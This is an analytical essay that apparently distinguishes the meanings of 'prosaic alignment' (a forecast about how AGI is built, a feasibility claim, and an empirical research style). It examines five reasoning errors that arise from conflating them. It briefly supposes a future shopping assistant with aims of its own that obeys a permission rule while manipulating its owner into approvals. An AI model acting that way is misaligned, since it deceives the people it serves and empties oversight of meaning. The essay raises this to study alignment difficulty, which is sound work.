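A reader of Leike's article explained why that may be difficult. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have an even chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if ten copies of the same model share a blind spot, the chance is still one in two. A research project also involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot or which result looks worth pursuing, so people can't simply check them at the end. Leike suggested having models replicate a result many times, but that wouldn't help if every copy made the same misjudgement.

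Barak rejects the view that current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to AI. He expects the remaining work to take many rounds of experiments, while companies use AI for increasingly important things. He also doesn't believe that alignment is missing "one clever idea". If he is right, no deeper theory of intelligence is necessary, and the feasibility claim is true provided the experiments succeed in time.

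So far nobody has needed such a theory to make models behave well. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why models learn Claude's constitution better from documents about it than from conversations, but their method worked anyway. This shows that people can align today's models without a theory, at least most of the time. It is very weak evidence that they can align an AGI without one, because a theory would matter most where trial and error stops being safe or where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

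Another writer drew a useful comparison with steam engines in early 2026. Engineers built effective steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics. An engineer in 1800 could have pointed to many that ran well, but for much of this period engines also exploded and killed people. Making them reasonably safe took until about 1900, and by then physicists had developed thermodynamics.

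## What mistakes follow when one meaning is swapped for another?

Someone who uses "prosaic alignment" for both a forecast about AGI and a way of doing research can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The construction hypothesis and the feasibility claim can each be true or false regardless of the other, and experiments on today's models can be useful or useless in any of those cases. The table describes a possible world for six of the eight combinations.

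| What happens | Construction hypothesis | Feasibility claim | Experiments on today's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds AGI by scaling up language models, and safety methods tested on small models keep working. | True | True | Useful |
| AGI is a huge language model. Theorists work out on paper how to supervise it, and years of chatbot experiments contribute nothing. | True | True | Useless |
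| AGI is a huge language model that nobody can align without a theory they lack. Experiments reveal this in time, and its developers keep it switched off. | True | False | Useful |
| AGI is a huge language model that nobody can align without a theory they lack. Smaller models behaved well, so experiments gave no warning. | True | False | Useless |
| Somebody builds AGI from a new learning algorithm. People could have aligned a huge language model, but their methods don't work on this system. | False | True | Useless |
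| Researchers build AGI from a deep theory of intelligence, without which nobody could have aligned any AGI. Lessons from language models help them test its learned parts. | False | False | Useful |

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AGI of this kind from scratch. He also thinks that getting from the algorithm's first impressive result to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work. MIRI once hoped for something closer to the last row.

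### "Most safety work is prosaic, so the hypothesis was right"

This argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most AI safety researchers now do prosaic alignment.
2. Prosaic alignment is preparation for an AGI built without fundamentally new ideas.
3. So most experts expect such an AGI, and they are probably right.

The first premise is true of the experimental style. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time workers, mostly at AI companies, try to align models by adjusting them until their outputs improve. The second premise is true of prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a researcher can do this work without expecting AGI to be prosaic.

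Arb Research's summary of the reasoning behind the work starts from the idea that language models might scale to AGI, and adds several assumptions about why aligning them may be easy. For one branch of the work, it lists "prosaic alignment" as a related topic next to "alignment-by-default", a prediction that things will go well. A reader could conclude that the 500 people doing the work had endorsed that prediction, when many of them may simply have taken a job.

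What researchers work on is only weak evidence for the construction hypothesis. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, and thinks safety work would be 95 per cent likely to centre on language models if it were true and 85 per cent likely if it were false. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the hypothesis is true in 500, and safety work centres on language models in 475 of those. It also does so in 425 of the 500 worlds where the hypothesis is false. Safety work therefore centres on language models in 900 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 475 of them, so learning this fact should raise the person's probability from 50 to about 53 per cent.

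These figures are only illustrative, but there is a good reason for the 85 per cent. Language models are the most capable general systems that anyone can study now, whatever AGI turns out to be. Anthropic's first paper, quoted in *What just happened?*, gave roughly this reason for working on them. It said that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no highly capable general-purpose AI to investigate, but that language models had removed this excuse.

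Better evidence would be an event that is much less likely if the hypothesis is false. For example, Byrnes thinks that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Suppose the chance of seeing a language model do this by some agreed date is 60 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 20 per cent if it is false. It would then happen in 300 of the 500 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 100 of the 500 where it is false, so seeing it should raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 75 per cent. The same increase would take about ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the popularity of language models.

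Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the error is possible but not common. But *What just happened?* says people made the reverse inference, taking the success of Christiano's predictions about AI as evidence that OpenAI had the right research directions and strategy. Christiano could have been right about how AI would develop while OpenAI was wrong about how to make it safe. *What just happened?* also says that events have vindicated Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI, but it gives a relevant reason: AGI is much closer, and people haven't learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence on the way.

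### "The experiments work, so AGI will be built this way"

An alignment experiment measures whether a model does what people want with the abilities it has, which is little evidence of what abilities its successors could have. If researchers train a language model to stop inventing quotations, it would be a mistake to conclude from their success that language models are the route to AGI. That conclusion assumes that any kind of system people can control can become an AGI, but a pocket calculator never will, even though a programmer can make it perfectly obedient.

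There is no clear published example of this error either, but Byrnes describes a related habit. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think of language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If he asks them directly, many agree that AI algorithms might change in important ways first, but he says they answer every other question about the future as if no such change will come. It's easy to see how this could happen to someone who works on language models every day, even if no experiment has given them a reason to rule out other kinds of AI.

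The best defence of the inference is that successful alignment work can influence which systems people build. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how awkward GPT-3 was to use before it was trained to follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user might list other fruits with their translations, then write "apple" and leave its translation blank. RLHF turned such models into assistants that anyone could use. *What just happened?* argues that ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the field, and quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

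Experiments that make language models useful therefore make companies more likely to pursue AGI through them. If several approaches could produce AGI, this might determine which one does so first. But money can't make an unworkable approach succeed. And if Byrnes is right about how little computing power his algorithm will need, people with hardly any money could also develop it.

### "The experiments miss the hard problems, so the whole approach fails"

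This error makes prosaic alignment look worse than it is:

1. Experiments on today's models don't address the hardest problems in alignment.
2. Prosaic alignment consists of experiments on today's models.
3. So AGI won't be prosaic, or all research that assumes it will be is worthless.

Even if the first premise is true, we can't infer from it how companies will build AGI. They may build it the prosaic way and leave the hard problems unsolved, which is what MIRI feared. The argument also doesn't discredit all research on prosaic AGI, because some of it isn't experimental in this sense. Christiano looked for worst-case failures on paper, and ARC proves theorems about neural networks.

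Some published arguments come close to this mistake. In the 2021 thread, a participant had to point out that rejecting the feasibility claim is different from rejecting experiments. Wentworth dismissed prosaic alignment "as a category" in 2024, but he didn't conclude that AGI would be built some other way, and he made an exception for interpretability.

People also disagree about what the original criticism was. In an online discussion from the time of GPT-4, one participant remembered many people around MIRI complaining that prosaic alignment work was "kind of useless" because it missed the hard parts of aligning superintelligence. Another remembered the complaint as being that machine learning is naturally opaque and hard to align, so researchers should develop alternatives. This participant recalled hardly anyone predicting that a roughly human-level machine would be easy to make follow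 commands and accept being switched off, and that trouble would start only with superintelligence.

The good behaviour of today's models counts against the critics if they predicted that machine learning would be hard to align at any level, but it is what they expected if they predicted that human-level systems would be easy to align. Someone who remembers only that "prosaic alignment misses the hard problems" can't tell whether the critics have been right so far.

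Critics can criticize the research without drawing any conclusion about AGI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* finds very little research that addresses the core difficulties and has a plan for solving them within five years. It attributes this partly to a shortage of excellent researchers, and notes that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on its scalable alignment team. Hiring more people might ease that shortage, whatever kind of AI they eventually have to align.

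The opposite mistake is to conclude that experiments on today's models are worthless if the construction hypothesis is false. One sceptic about language models wrote that finding safety research useful now makes sense if future AI will be a bigger version of today's, then gave reasons to doubt that it will be. Those doubts weaken the case for such research but don't destroy it, because, as Christiano argued in 2016, an AGI based on a new idea would probably still use many familiar techniques.

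Another commenter accepted that a completely new kind of AI might make many of the most concrete safety techniques useless, but thought this would make the situation worse, not better. That is right, because people would then have fewer working safeguards.

### "AGI is being built prosaically, so aligning it is an ordinary task"

An AGI built with familiar techniques could still be hard to align. Concluding that it would be easy assumes that familiar techniques always produce systems that are easy to control. Christiano warned in 2016 that people might know how to build a prosaic AGI before they knew how to align it.

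An ordinary method could work for one version of a system and fail for a later one. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to ask its owner's permission before any large purchase. The rule works well as long as the assistant is no more persuasive than a human salesperson. But suppose a later version has an aim of its own and is superhumanly persuasive. It can think of many ways to ask and choose the one most likely to get a yes, so the rule no longer protects the owner even though the assistant always follows it.

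The commenter who described this danger expected it to be hard to notice at first. As assistants improved, owners would approve more of their suggestions, which could mean either that the suggestions were better or that the assistants had become better at getting what they wanted. The danger depends on the assistant having aims of its own, and current models may have no lasting aims. But the company's use of familiar training methods isn't enough to rule the danger out.

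Developers also plan to use AI systems to design their successors. As *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out, the resulting superintelligence could work completely differently from today's models and need completely different alignment methods.

This may also be a mistake, because the best-known optimists argue from how models behave rather than how people build them. For instance, *Alignment will happen by default* relies on how well models have behaved under heavy reinforcement learning, which is at least relevant to the feasibility claim.

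Some researchers are encouraged by language models but still think alignment will take an enormous effort. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says the properties of language models are the main reason its author has become less worried over the past five years or so. Yet the author thinks AI safety will take more person-years of work than making steam engines safe did, though probably fewer than the Apollo programme. The author guesses that 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done, and doesn't expect people to finish in time.

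Even if alignment needs no new theory, the work could still be too large to finish in time. Barak doubts that alignment is missing one clever idea, but he expects it to take much more than routine work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls for ways to use large amounts of computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions. It also argues that researchers must go beyond studying one model in one conversation and learn to monitor and align vast numbers of agents working together.

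Finishing the work of alignment wouldn't make AGI an ordinary product either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AGI that pursued its users' goals could let a small group take control of everyone else. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this danger, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys.

### "Whatever produces AGI will turn out to be prosaic"

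Another possible error is to call AGI prosaic because its techniques are familiar by the time someone judges the forecast, even if they weren't when the forecast was made. Techniques become familiar once they work, so any AGI would qualify. The commenter who noticed this in December 2025 did not make the error, since they were objecting to the name rather than defending the construction hypothesis.

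A weaker version is more common. Byrnes says one popular reply to his view is that if superintelligence needs a new approach, that approach will be "just" another kind of machine learning. He disputes the word "just" because two learning algorithms can differ greatly in how much computing power they need and how likely they are to deceive people. People who reply this way keep the label but make it so broad that it no longer indicates whether today's safety research will apply.

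*New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the question more precise by treating AI systems as a family tree and asking what most recent ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. That ancestor could be an early language model, which would make AGI a close relative of today's chatbots. It could also be the deep learning of about 2010, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects, or only the neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s. A forecast that names the ancestor can later be shown to be wrong.

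How closely AGI is related to language models gives a rough idea of which experimental results are likely to apply to it. If AGI is developed from language models, results about how RLHF can go wrong may well apply. If the two share only deep learning, results about neural networks in general are more likely to apply. AGI may not fit neatly into either case, though, because engineers can combine a language model with something unrelated to it.

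The essay mainly argues that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new idea. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Nine years had passed since the transformer without an equally important advance. By this rule, the chance that the wait will last at least another *t* years is 9/(9 + *t*). For three years, that is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of such an advance within that time.

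This is a very crude way to forecast research, and even an advance as big as the transformer might not be enough for AGI. But it does answer the argument that AGI must be far away because it needs a new idea. People who argue this mistake a claim about how people will build AGI for a claim about when they will build it.

Opponents of the hypothesis can move the boundary too. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, betting that there is a new architecture to find that would be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling won't produce AGI. But in the quoted remark Altman says only that he thinks a better architecture exists, not that AGI needs one. Scaling existing architectures could still produce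 AGI, even if a better one would get there faster.

If somebody finds such an architecture and builds AGI with it, supporters will be tempted to call it ordinary engineering and opponents to call it a fundamentally new idea. Both would be more believable if they said now how they would classify it. On the strict reading of Christiano's definition, it would probably be engineering, as the transformer was. On the loose reading, with a cut-off date of 2026, it would be a new idea, so the AGI wouldn't be prosaic.

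### In defence of the looser usage

People can still call experiments on language models "prosaic alignment" without misusing the phrase. Words change their meaning, and Christiano chose one that already meant "ordinary". If a researcher says "I do prosaic alignment, mostly on chatbots", a colleague will understand. Context usually makes the meaning clear in writing too. When Arb Research remarks that Chinese AI companies often lack even "prosaic safeguards", nobody will take this as a forecast about AGI.

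Both meanings also apply to many of the same people. If Byrnes's estimate is roughly correct, someone who experiments on language models probably expects AGI to develop from them. AISafety.info presents this expectation as the reason for the experiments, and for many researchers it is. Correcting these researchers every time they use the phrase would be pedantic and wouldn't change what anyone believes.

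The looser usage causes trouble when an argument depends on the phrase keeping the same meaning throughout. The word "alignment" has had similar problems. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* lists several confusions, such as treating a model that seems aligned as one that people have good reason to trust, and notes that they all make the situation look better than it is. Swapping the meanings of "prosaic" can likewise make the evidence for prosaic AGI look stronger or alignment look easier, but it can also make useful experiments look worthless.

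### Which remedy works best?

One remedy is to date the term, as in "prosaic by 2016 standards", so that people can't move the cut-off date after AGI arrives. This doesn't prevent the other four errors, because a dated label can still refer to either a forecast or a way of working.

Another is to state the claim in full. Instead of "prosaic alignment is working", someone could write "training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail in tests of 2026 models". Readers can then easily see that the sentence gives no information about how people will build AGI. This prevents all five errors, but it's too cumbersome for everyday conversation or job titles.

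A third option is to use "prosaic" only for the AI and call the method "empirical". ARC's research would then be described as mostly theoretical work on prosaic AI, and a researcher who expects AGI to need a new idea could do empirical work without seeming to contradict herself. Wentworth's dispute with Gao would also have been clearer. If Wentworth had said that *empirical* alignment made no progress on the hard problems, he would have had to say straight away that he didn't mean interpretability, which is largely empirical.

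*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* similarly proposes splitting "alignment" into "aimability", which means getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. These words are precise, but readers have to learn them, whereas everyone in the field already uses "empirical".

The best compromise is to use "prosaic" for the AI and "empirical" for the method in ordinary conversation, and to give the full claim and its date whenever an argument depends on them. Because "prosaic" sounds reassuring, people could still conclude that a prosaic AI must be easy to align.
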